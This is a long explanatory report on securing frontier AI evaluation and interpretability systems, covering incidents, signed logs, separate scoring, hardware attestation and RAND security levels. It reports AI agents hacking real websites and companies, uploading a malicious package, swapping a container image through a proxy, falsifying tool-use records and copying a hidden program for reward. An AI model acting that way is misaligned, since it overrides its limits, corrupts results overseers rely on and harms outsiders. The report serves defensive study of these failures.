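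Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* concentrates on one scenario, in which a model helps a dishonest employee get into a database. Engineers had invented a company name for the target and checked that nobody used it, but missed a little-known website that did. In a few runs, the model then attacked the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular says the site was easy to break into, and says it has no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems or a leak of customer data.

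Google's case involved three companies in May. Gemini got into one of them by repeatedly guessing passwords, according to *Google Gemini accessed protected systems of 3 real companies* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic described a different fictional scenario in each of its first three incidents. Both accounts could be accurate if Irregular means only the incident that its customers shared. Still, a lab that relied on Irregular's summary and searched only for that scenario would have missed the malicious package that Claude uploaded to PyPI.

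Irregular's chief executive said in November that the company fixed the setup error that gave AI tests internet access the day it found it, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). The company found the error about six months after Anthropic's earliest known incident. Irregular explains that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a hacking test.

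The public learned of the problem slowly. In early August, Irregular declined to tell The Record whether it had affected other clients. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular had told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed its case only in September. Constantin argues that the incidents were mostly a problem with one supplier, although they looked like four labs losing control of four models. That is right about the open connection, but Anthropic's later assessment also found fault with its models' behaviour.

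Irregular's chief executive co-wrote RAND's study of how to protect model weights, so expertise in the subject was evidently not enough. From April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in August it admitted that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

Neither evaluator is known to have lost any weights, and the people who were harmed or nearly harmed were strangers. But an intruder at either organisation could have found keys to frontier models with their safeguards off, so a lab's inventory of safety tools should include its evaluators' systems.

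### When security becomes an excuse

A lab could use security concerns as a reason to refuse difficult audits. It decides which secrets are too sensitive to share, and it benefits commercially if nobody finds a problem before launch. Outsiders can't easily check its reasons because the evidence is also secret, and an evaluator that complains may not be invited back.

Only some restrictions have a plausible security purpose. Keeping weights on the lab's own servers clearly protects them. Giving an evaluator four days instead of 20 adds very little protection, because a thief with access to the weights would probably need less than four.

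Short deadlines may make audits less secure. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. It doesn't blame the incidents on haste, but it now wants to review each environment again before every run, which will be hard to do well in two or three days. More time would help both sides, although it would take up lab staff time and might delay a release. The lab might also change the model during a longer audit, in which case the auditor would need to retest the final version.

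The amount of access should depend on what the lab wants to conclude. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the results. A lab that refuses white-box tests can still release its model, but it shouldn't claim that outsiders have ruled out hidden behaviours.

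The terms below would meet most of the reasonable concerns on both sides. Some come from existing practice, while others are suggestions.

| Term | Why the lab needs it | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay on the lab's machines, and agreed white-box tests run there | There is no extra copy to steal | She can use activations, gradients and fine-tuning |
| At least 20 business days for a major model | Staff can check the test environment first | She can write new tests and repeat odd results |
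| Named accounts that expire, with logs that both sides keep | It can trace misuse | She can show what she did |
| A list of the auditor's tools, subcontractors and outside connections | It can find weak suppliers | She learns which tools need approval before the clock starts |
| A written reason for each refusal, with the closest safe alternative | It can protect a specific secret | She can challenge a vague excuse |
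| Redaction of named secrets only, with an outsider comparing both versions | Sensitive details stay private | The lab can't remove an unwelcome conclusion |
| The right to publish what she requested and did not receive | Its other claims become more credible | Readers can see the limits of the audit |
| Notice of any incident within 24 hours, to every lab affected | It can revoke keys and search its own records | She gets help with containment |

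The last term would have made a difference when the UK institute stopped its runs on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI has said it will review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring and incident notices.

Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate its four incidents already includes some generous terms. According to Anthropic, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it. OpenAI's outside reviewers had six days and a much narrower brief.

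Strict security terms could also exclude small evaluators. A university group might not be able to afford the live monitoring and supervised escape tests that Anthropic now asks of outside testers, and a lab with such terms would then be evaluated only by large firms that depend on its business. The lab could lend the group a secured environment, as long as an outsider had checked that the lab wasn't using the environment to read the group's private test questions.

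## Checking that evaluation results have not been altered

Whether a lab or an outside auditor runs an evaluation, the people who decide on a release often see only the final score. Several programs handle that score first, and a malicious package in any of them could change it.

The change can be small. On a test with 500 tasks, altering ten target answers can move the score by 2 percentage points, and few people would reread all 500 answers to find the altered ones.

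### The path of a result

An evaluation result starts with a dataset of questions and target answers. The harness loads the dataset, often starts a container for each task, and gives the task to the model. A scorer checks the model's work, the harness writes the score to a log, and somebody turns the log into a published figure. Each step needs a record so that anyone who later doubts the figure can trace it back to the dataset.

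| Step | What could go wrong | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Somebody changes a question or a target answer | Digest of the dataset, and who approved it |
| Container image | The task runs on the wrong software | Digest of the image that each machine actually started |
| Model | The harness tests a different model, or uses the wrong settings | Digest of the weights, the instructions and settings, and which safeguards were on |
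| Harness | A malicious package changes prompts or answers | Digests of the harness and all its packages |
| Scorer | It marks wrong answers as right, or the reverse | Scorer version, any grading model and its prompt, and the model's full answers |
| Log | Somebody edits a score | A signed copy on a system that the harness can't change |
| Published figure | Somebody leaves out runs or makes a mistake in the sums | The script that calculated the figure, and a list of every run |

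The image record should come from the machine that started the container, because a configuration file shows only which image somebody asked for.

At the last step, a lab can mislead people without altering any data, by publishing only the results it likes. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If a lab has to register each run before starting it, it can't leave out poor results unnoticed.

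These records also can't show whether the questions were in the model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of this for about half of the 31 models it examined.

### False passes and false alarms

OpenAI uses tests such as ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If a hacking score understates the model's ability, the company might release the model with safeguards that are too weak. An overstated score might lead it to delay the release or add safeguards the model doesn't need.

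A lab will probably find a false alarm on its own, because staff who want to launch the model have a reason to look for mistakes in a bad result. They have much less reason to question a good one, so the lab might discover a false pass only after somebody has misused the model. If the lab has published the weights by then, it can't take them back.

Suppose that acting on a false pass would cost 50 times as much as repeating the test. Repeating it is then worthwhile if the chance of a false pass is more than

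1 / 50 = 2%

The ratio is invented, and it would be far higher for a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A lab should repeat a test with such high stakes even when it thinks tampering is unlikely.

Cheating that raises a model's score makes it look more dangerous than it is on a hacking test, but safer than it is on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The lab should note beside each test whether high or low scores make a model look safe, and check those scores most carefully.

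### The replaced test image

Starting on 9 July 2026, during the incident at OpenAI described earlier, a model under test tampered with the package proxy, Artifactory. It made the proxy cache a different container image under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The replacement came from an outside account that agents were using. A machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the replacement. The flaw in Artifactory is now listed as CVE-2026-66384.

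OpenAI said the agent was trying to get the replacement to run on its own assigned target, which would have let it complete its task. The company confirmed that the replacement had reached the cache but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run it. Wijk and colleagues likewise never saw the proxy deliver an altered target, although they found small falsified records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

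This is fairly good evidence that the replacement didn't affect other results. However, agents had administrator control of the proxy at several points that summer, so the proxy's logs may not be reliable. The evidence would be stronger if every machine had kept its own record of the image it started.

If the replacement had worked, it would have raised the score on a hacking test, probably causing a false alarm. A wrong image could also hide a dangerous ability by making tasks impossible.

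On 19 July, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents interfered with a live test by taking over connection points in a CyberGym environment that other agents were using. Any scores from that environment that day are suspect, whichever image it ran.

OpenAI also says that the attempts it observed to falsify tool-use records never affected the logs its graders and monitors saw. This is hard to reconcile with the outside reviewers' 7% figure, unless the transcripts OpenAI gave the reviewers differed from those logs. A lab should assume that a capable model can falsify any record written on a machine the model controls.

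### Fixed inputs and signed logs

A machine that requested the CyberGym image by its digest would have rejected the replacement. The same check works for datasets. As with packages, the lab should record the digests in advance and keep them where evaluation jobs can't change them.

Logs need different protection because their contents aren't known in advance. Any package running under the same account as Inspect can normally edit Inspect's log files. A lab can send each entry, as soon as the harness produces it, to an append-only log on another machine, where the harness can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Each entry includes a digest of the one before, so if an entry is edited, it no longer matches the digest in the next one. The logging machine also signs each entry with a key that the harness never holds.

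These measures protect an entry only after it reaches the logging machine. A compromised harness could send a false score, and the machine would sign it. Signed packages have the same weakness. VentureBeat reports that 84 malicious package versions published in May 2026 carried valid provenance.

The log should contain the model's full answers as well as the scores. If somebody later finds a fault in the scorer, the lab can rescore the answers without rerunning the model.

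### Keeping the scorer out of the model's reach

A scorer usually has to run a model's code to test it, and the code can then interfere with the scoring. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated auditor that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks.

Running the scorer outside the sandbox only partly protects evaluation results. Inspect does this, but according to Houlamy and colleagues, its scorers typically run the agent's code inside the agent's sandbox. Anything the agent changed there can affect the score.

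Their own system, SplitBench, runs the agent, the tests and the grading in three separate places. When the agent finishes, SplitBench copies its work into a fresh environment and runs it on the test inputs. A separate grader holds the expected answers, compares them with the outputs and assigns the score. Code that takes over the fresh environment can produce wrong outputs, but it can't read the expected answers or set the score.

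Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks from two existing benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's verdicts matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of agents' attempts. At that rate, six or seven verdicts in 500 would differ, which could move a score by up to 1.3 percentage points. A lab that switches graders should rescore its old answers before comparing them with new ones.

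The researchers then had agents attack the converted tasks. The agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench blocked three quarters of the attacks they finished. The attacks that got through mostly relied on tests that were already weak in the source benchmarks, which a program could pass without doing what the task required, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. SplitBench also rejected all 429 attacks in a separate set, 230 of which the original graders had accepted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers accepted a converted task only if it rejected its attacks.

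Separation matters in training too. OpenAI found that one agent had gained access to a hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and earned a reward. That reward taught the model to cheat, whereas the same copying in an evaluation would only have produced one wrong score.

### A second run on separate systems

A lab can repeat an important evaluation on systems that a different team has built. The second team should use its own machines and accounts, build or fetch its own container images, and keep its own log. If both runs get the same bad image from the same proxy, their results will match and both be wrong. Using a different evaluation harness is better still, although it may phrase prompts differently and so change the score even if nothing has been tampered with.

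The teams can compare their software before running anything. With a reproducible build, the same source code always produces an identical file, so two teams that build it separately should get the same digest. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who gets a different digest and publishes it can expose a substitution. If both teams build the same malicious source code, their digests will still match.

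The second team can also run its scorer on the first run's saved answers, which takes less computing than a full second run. If the scorer follows fixed rules, the two sets of scores should match exactly, and any difference needs an explanation. This tests only the scorer, because a compromised harness could have changed the answers before saving them. A full second run doubles the computing required, so a lab might reserve it for results that support a release decision.

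### Hardware-attested evaluation

All these checks depend on the lab's staff keeping honest records. Hardware attestation can let an outsider verify a result without having to trust the lab as much. It uses confidential computing, which runs code in the protected area of memory described earlier.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an evaluation that works like this:

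1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and dataset.
2. A protected area starts, and the hardware signs a digest of its software. The auditor and the model's developer each check the digest.
3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the code and dataset. Neither can read what the other sent.
4. The software in the protected area computes digests of all three and runs the test in a sandbox.
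5. The hardware signs a statement that links those digests to the result, and the software publishes the statement in a public log.

When somebody uses the model later, another protected area can check that the model's digest matches the one in the log. This shows whether the released model is the one the auditor tested, which even a perfect evaluation record does not show.

The 2025 prototype was very slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary processors because the researchers' hardware couldn't protect a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. At those speeds, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours on the prototype and about 8 minutes on the GPU.

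Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at about twice that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. Their own price table suggests that the second figure is too low. It gives $0.12 per 100,000 tokens for the GPU, $2.61 for an ordinary processor without protection, and $5.80 for the protected version:

2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 22

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

The published figure appears to leave out the overhead of the protection. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

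Newer hardware has removed most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) ran attested evaluations of three small models on a protected NVIDIA H100 GPU. Computing the digests and signatures added between 0.1% and 11.2% to the running time. The overhead was highest when the dataset stayed on disk, because the system computed a digest of each record as the test read it. This prevents anyone from swapping a record between the check and its use in the test.

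The PAL\*M figures don't include the cost of running in a protected area in the first place. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts that at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Even at the top of both ranges, an evaluation would take only about 19% longer:

1.07 × 1.112 ≈ 1.19

Schnabl and colleagues also noted that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together, which ruled out large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between GPUs.

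In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported the first live evaluation of this kind on a proprietary model. A 2024 pilot had tested only GPT-2 on five questions. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a protected area against private safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Some covered weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, held the encryption keys for the prompts and answers and evaluated the answers. Agreeing on legal terms and reviewing code took more effort than the computing.

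The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. Parts of its model software were too difficult to replace with open code, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect everything. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system builds. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that verified the hardware's signature. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can run such a test without exchanging their secrets, but weaker evidence that one could catch the other cheating.

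Attestation has more basic limits. Everyone who relies on it has to trust the hardware maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack protected areas. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Attestation also doesn't protect against a malicious package in the approved software, as explained earlier.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also stop a model that alters its own harness, because the digest would no longer match. That would require continuing to measure the software during the run, but the measurements they describe happen as each layer loads.

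For now, attestation is most useful when an auditor and a lab don't trust each other. A lab checking its own work will get more from digests, separate scoring and a protected log, which it can set up without special hardware.

### Checking the system with a reference model

A lab can also test the evaluation system itself by running an older model, whose score it has measured many times, alongside the new one. If the older model's score has changed, something in the evaluation system has probably changed.

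Suppose the reference model is known to score 60% on 500 tasks. Scores vary by chance, and the standard error measures by how much:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

About 95% of unaltered runs will score within two standard errors, or between 55.6% and 64.4%. The lab could investigate any score outside that range, at a rate of about one unnecessary investigation in every 20 unaltered runs. The table shows how often this rule would detect a real shift.

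| Real shift in the score | Standard errors | Chance that one run falls outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.9 | 14% |
| 5 points | 2.3 | 61% |
| 10 points | 4.6 | Over 99% |

Chance alone would produce a 10-point shift in only about 1 in 200,000 runs, so a shift that large stands out. A 2-point shift is hard to distinguish from chance, because more than a third of honest runs differ from 60% by at least that much. Attestable Audits reports that the same compressed model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% in three 500-question runs on different machines, and attributes the differences to random sampling.

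To detect a 2-point shift, the lab could run the reference model ten times, which would reduce the standard error to about 0.7 points and make the shift nearly three standard errors. Comparing scores on individual tasks would take fewer runs. If the reference model always chooses its most likely next token, its answers should barely change between runs, so even a few altered scores would be visible.

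The calculation assumes that the lab knows the 60% figure precisely. If that figure comes from a single earlier run, both scores vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. Two runs with unaltered results could then easily differ by 5 points.

Suppose the reference model scores 59%, close to its expected score. The dataset, image, harness, scorer and log together produced that result, so a badly broken scorer or a large alteration affecting all models is unlikely. But the result doesn't show that the system treated the new model the same way. Malicious code might alter results only for a model with a certain name, so the lab should run both models under codenames, in the same batch and in random order.

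A passing reference run is also poor evidence that the new model hasn't tampered with the results. At OpenAI, the model under test caused the image replacement. An older model might never have tried this, in which case its score would have looked normal.

A small shift in a score matters more when the score is close to the threshold for a decision. If a lab adds safeguards at a score of 40% or higher and the new model scores 15%, tampering would have to hide 25 points to change the outcome. A reference run would almost certainly reveal a shift that large if it affected every model. If the new model scores 39%, the lab should repeat the test or add the safeguards anyway.

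### Deciding which past results to discard

When a lab learns that one of its tools was compromised, it should stop relying on the affected results but keep the files for investigators. Its review should start from the earliest date the compromise could have begun.

Next, it should use the run records to find out where the compromised version was present and what it could have changed.

| What the records show | Decision |
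|---|---|
| The compromised version was not present, and nobody could have used credentials it stole to change the result | Keep the result |
| It ran only after the model's answers were in the protected log, for example in a scorer or a charting tool | Score the saved answers again on a clean system |
| It ran while the model was answering, for example in the harness, gateway or container image | Discard the result and repeat the run |
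| The records are missing, or the tool could have changed them | Treat the result as affected and repeat the run |

Suppose a lab ran 60 evaluations while a malicious package was available. Its records show that 20 used the package, and that 12 of those used it only to score answers already in the protected log. The lab can keep the other 40 results, rescore 12 and repeat 8. Without those records, it would have to repeat all 60.

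With the 50-to-1 cost ratio used earlier, the lab should repeat a passing result unless it can put the chance of a false pass below 2%. Altered scores are unlikely if the malware only stole passwords, as was apparently true of the malicious LiteLLM releases, but few malware investigations can justify an estimate that low.

The lab should first repeat the tests for dangerous abilities that models passed, especially those used to justify deploying a model already in use and those with results close to a threshold. Meanwhile, it should tell everyone who relied on the original results and consider restoring stricter safeguards. It can leave tests whose results nobody used for a decision until later.

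If the lab can't repeat a test because it has deleted the model or the questions have become public, it should withdraw the score and reconsider any decision that depended on it, even if the score was probably correct.

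## Judging whether a lab's controls are enough

A lab can have every control described so far and still be easy to rob if the controls don't cover the right machines. To find out, a reviewer can work through five steps:

1. Decide which attackers the lab needs to withstand.
2. Use the inventory to trace each route from a safety tool to the weights, and from a safety tool to a release decision.
3. For each route, name the control that should block it and ask for evidence that it works.
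4. Judge the lab by its weakest route, because a competent attacker will look for that one.
5. Keep separate verdicts for theft and tampering, since a lab can be good at preventing one and poor at preventing the other.

RAND's 2024 study is very useful for judging a lab's controls against theft. There is no equally developed framework for judging controls against altered results, so the reviewer has to rely more on past incidents.

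### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and in government. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, ranked by capacity. It then defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5. Each security level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

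| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures for outside software | Measures for access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Check a program's reputation before using it | Access controls and a log |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Review suppliers' security | Keep weights on servers and log sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Keep a software inventory, and hold suppliers to the lab's own standard | A restricted interface, with approval by more than one person for sensitive use |
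| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Run only approved programs, all built to a recognised standard for tamper resistance | Output limits enforced by hardware, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable supplier | Except in production, a network with no outside connection |

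RAND divides supply chain attacks into those that come through services and equipment, through code the lab includes in its own, and through vendors that hold its information. It lists deliberate compromise of machine learning software separately. In 2024, the experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply chain attacks were. The LiteLLM attacks have since shown that ordinary criminals can carry them out.

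The levels are easy to misuse. RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and warns that extra spending on defending against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab with excellent encryption is still exposed if it has forgotten a copy of its weights on an old server.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed about whether higher levels would help, since some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A lab's claim to meet SL4 is therefore less informative than it seems, unless the lab also explains which measures it has adopted.

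### What SL3 means for research tools

SL3 is the lowest level that makes sense for safety tools near valuable weights, because RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, and a malicious package in a researcher's job starts with an insider's permissions. RAND similarly notes that measures against insiders also work against attackers who pose as them.

At SL3, any code that reaches the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, all of it well established. The usual interpretability setup fails this test. SAELens alone brings in at least 32 packages by a rough count, all running in the same process as the model. A server that accepts only a fixed list of operations would come much closer to meeting the standard. A lab that lets researchers load frontier weights in their own notebooks shouldn't claim SL3 for its research, however good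 its other security is.

RAND's framework covers evaluations less clearly. RAND considered five settings: training, research on large trained models, internal use, public APIs, and copies that another organisation runs. An evaluation that loads the weights fits under research. One that only calls an API falls mostly outside the framework, even if the lab uses the result to decide whether to release the model.

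Some SL3 measures would also catch tampering, such as regularly comparing machines with a known good configuration, and having an elite outside team run attack exercises and test what an insider could do. But RAND chose these measures to protect weights, and a lab could apply all of them without checking any target answers.

Some of the experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks a restricted interface would ease this conflict because fewer researchers would need direct access. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some called incredibly useful and others called ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. Anthropic has since introduced such limits, so at least one frontier lab finds them workable, though how low it has set them isn't public.

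### Research know-how and SL5

In July 2026 RAND extended its approach to research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal it and define five further security levels. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give it away. They mainly recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. Supply chain assurance starts at the third of these levels.

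An interpretability notebook or an evaluation log can describe an unreleased model in detail, and limits on outbound data volume don't protect files that small. A reviewer should therefore ask which research documents and weights each safety tool can read.

In 2024 RAND wrote that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The secure data centres that RAND proposed in August 2026 are designed to meet it, but only for running finished models.

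Others are turning SL5 into a standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers and national security leaders. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which argues that such standards need to preserve productivity.

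Lower levels are getting attention too. The agenda for a July workshop at the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a framework from the government's AI centre. A detailed SL3 standard would be more useful to most labs than anything written about SL5. The agenda also lists a RAND talk called "Integrity First: Receipts Not Vibes", which suggests some interest in the problem that the 2024 study left out.

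### What the three labs promise

Anthropic's main commitments are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It has separate columns for what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is recommended only in the industry column, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons and models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" that column's recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, carry out ambitious security research, and collect logs of all critical AI development work for automated analysis.

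A reviewer shouldn't treat ASL-3 and SL3 as equivalent, despite their similar names. SL3 covers insiders, including disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 leaves out many of the people whose accounts run interpretability tools.

The policy's main text sets no specific requirements for securing evaluation harnesses or interpretability libraries. Its industry recommendations do mention related issues, including central control of third-party applications and software updates, unauthorised changes to models, and the possibility that an AI system has manipulated the evidence about its own safety.

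The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for stronger security once a model reaches "High" capability. Its example controls include checks on outside software and independent security audits, but it doesn't use RAND's security levels.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for several dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Using these levels makes it the easiest of the three to compare with an outside benchmark, but recommending a level doesn't show that the company has reached it. Neither framework has separate rules for evaluation or interpretability software.

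The companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so a reviewer should record which version was in force when the lab made a decision.

OpenAI and Anthropic made much more specific commitments about evaluation machines in response to the summer's incidents. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes from its incident report. Anthropic set out rules for outside testers after its incidents and says it now also applies them internally. It also reports that its computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default and that fewer accounts have standing access to systems that hold model weights. A reviewer should look for measures like these, but both companies could drop them without changing their main frameworks.

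### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and chief executive Dario Amodei says no incident prompted the delay (announcement quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

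The six-week delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic takes security seriously. Amodei says that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a lot of time to give up. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused some training in the summer, but those pauses followed incidents. This delay is more impressive because it came before anything had gone wrong.

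The announcement is much weaker evidence that the weights are now secure. It implies that Anthropic judged its earlier security inadequate for the next model. A reviewer would want to know which tests that security failed and whether Anthropic passes them in January.

### Independent assessment

No public assessment has tested all three companies' research and evaluation systems against the same standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* analyses a policy, and METR's reviews focus on risks from the models themselves.

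Anthropic plans a third-party review about once a year, but it will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the company published every report on time and still miss a malicious package in its evaluation harness. Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information. That review should be more useful, because the reviewers see an almost complete text and can publish their disagreements.

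Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They could judge its controls better still, because they could watch an alert drill or look at the packages on a machine, which nobody can do from a published report. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has started working with some embedded evaluators.

### California and EU law

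California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the law sets no minimum level of security, and a vague framework is harder to break. Developers must report certain critical incidents within 15 days, but weight theft counts only if it results in death or injury.

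The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which all three companies have signed, explains how to comply. It asks signatories to protect model weights in storage and in use, to harden the software interfaces that give access to the weights, and to report serious security breaches, including weight theft, within five days.

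The code's rules on interfaces would plausibly cover an interpretability server. Neither set of rules specifies how to protect an evaluation harness that only calls an API.

A reporting deadline also helps only after the company has found the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that such duties start when a company knows about an incident, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. Legal compliance is the minimum for a reviewer to check, but it shows very little about whether the controls work.

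### The controls against the incidents

The next table gives judgments of how the controls would have affected the main incidents described earlier. "Shortened" includes cases where a control would have limited the damage. The judgments are based on hindsight and on the assumption that the lab applied each control properly.

| Incident | Prevented | Shortened | Not affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Pinning or a seven-day wait: machines would have kept the old version | Expiring credentials: stolen keys would have stopped working sooner | Limit on outbound volume: keys are tiny |
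| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Pinning or a seven-day wait, for the same reason | Installing without secrets: the malware would have found less to steal | Signature check: the official pipeline signed the release |
| Malicious axios in an OpenAI build job | Minimum package age: the bad versions lasted about three hours | Keeping the certificate out of the job: there would have been less at risk | Two-person approval for weights: the job didn't need them |
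| Fake OpenAI repository | List of permitted programs: the password stealer couldn't have run | Expiring credentials: stolen logins would have been useful for less time | Safetensors: victims ran a separate script |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Package mirror with no internet connection: the proxy was the way out | 30-minute stop rule: on 19 July the runs continued for over five hours | Stronger sandbox alone: it would still have allowed contact with the proxy |
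| Replaced test image at OpenAI | Image digests: a machine would have rejected the replacement | A record of each image started: staff could have ruled out affected scores quickly | Signed log: it would have faithfully recorded a score from the wrong image |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Connection test before each run: it would have revealed the open connection | Live monitoring: one incident went unnoticed for about seven months | Stronger sandbox alone: the internet was open by mistake |
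| UK AI Security Institute's tests | No internet access by default: agents used a connection that staff had provided | Live monitoring: the activity lasted three days before an alert | Stronger sandbox alone: the agents didn't try to break out |

Most of the preventive controls are routine and take little effort. Three of the eight incidents came through malicious packages, and pinning package versions or waiting before installing new releases would have stopped all three. Another three came from tests that could reach the internet. Someone could have blocked that access in advance, although at OpenAI this would have required checking the proxy as well as the sandbox.

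A stronger sandbox would have made little difference to those three tests. Buying better virtual machines in response to this year's incidents is a worthwhile improvement, but it may not address the actual problem.

The table can't be used to rank controls against weight theft, because nobody is known to have stolen weights in any of these incidents. Limits on outbound data volume would have prevented none of the incidents, yet they are among the best defences against someone copying a terabyte of weights. The table also leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

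### Ranking improvements at one lab

A hypothetical lab's best model takes up 1 terabyte. The lab's written policy requires two people to approve access to the weights, but all 60 of its interpretability researchers have permanent exceptions. The research network can send out 1 gigabit per second, although researchers normally export only 50 gigabytes a day. In the last night-time drill, staff took six hours to respond to an alert.

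The lab's package proxy downloads whatever a machine requests, with no waiting period. Evaluations run on separate machines through an API. They fetch container images by name through the same proxy and write their logs to a folder that any package in the harness can edit.

Against **weight theft**, its next three improvements should be:

1. **Lower the outbound limit to 100 megabits per second.** The whole model could currently leave in 2.2 hours, almost four hours before anybody responded. At the lower limit, a thief would have about 27% of it after six hours. The researchers' daily exports would take just over an hour, so few people would have much reason to object.
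2. **Replace the proxy with a mirror that has no internet connection and accepts only packages at least a week old.** This reduces the chance of installing a malicious package and closes a possible route out. It comes second because jobs that rely on live downloads will break, and fixing them could take weeks.
3. **End the 60 permanent exceptions.** Routine experiments would move to a restricted service, and anybody who still needed the weight files would get access that expires. This could be the biggest improvement of all, but the service might take months to build, and the first two measures would protect the lab in the meantime.

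The order would be different if staff had responded to the drill in 20 minutes. A thief would then have only 15% of the model even at the current speed, so the mirror should come first.

Against **altered results**, the list is different:

1. **Request container images and datasets by digest.** This should take days, and it blocks the kind of substitution that an agent attempted at OpenAI.
2. **Send the model's full answers and scores to a protected log.** At present, a malicious package could rewrite old results, and the lab would have to repeat every evaluation it couldn't trust.
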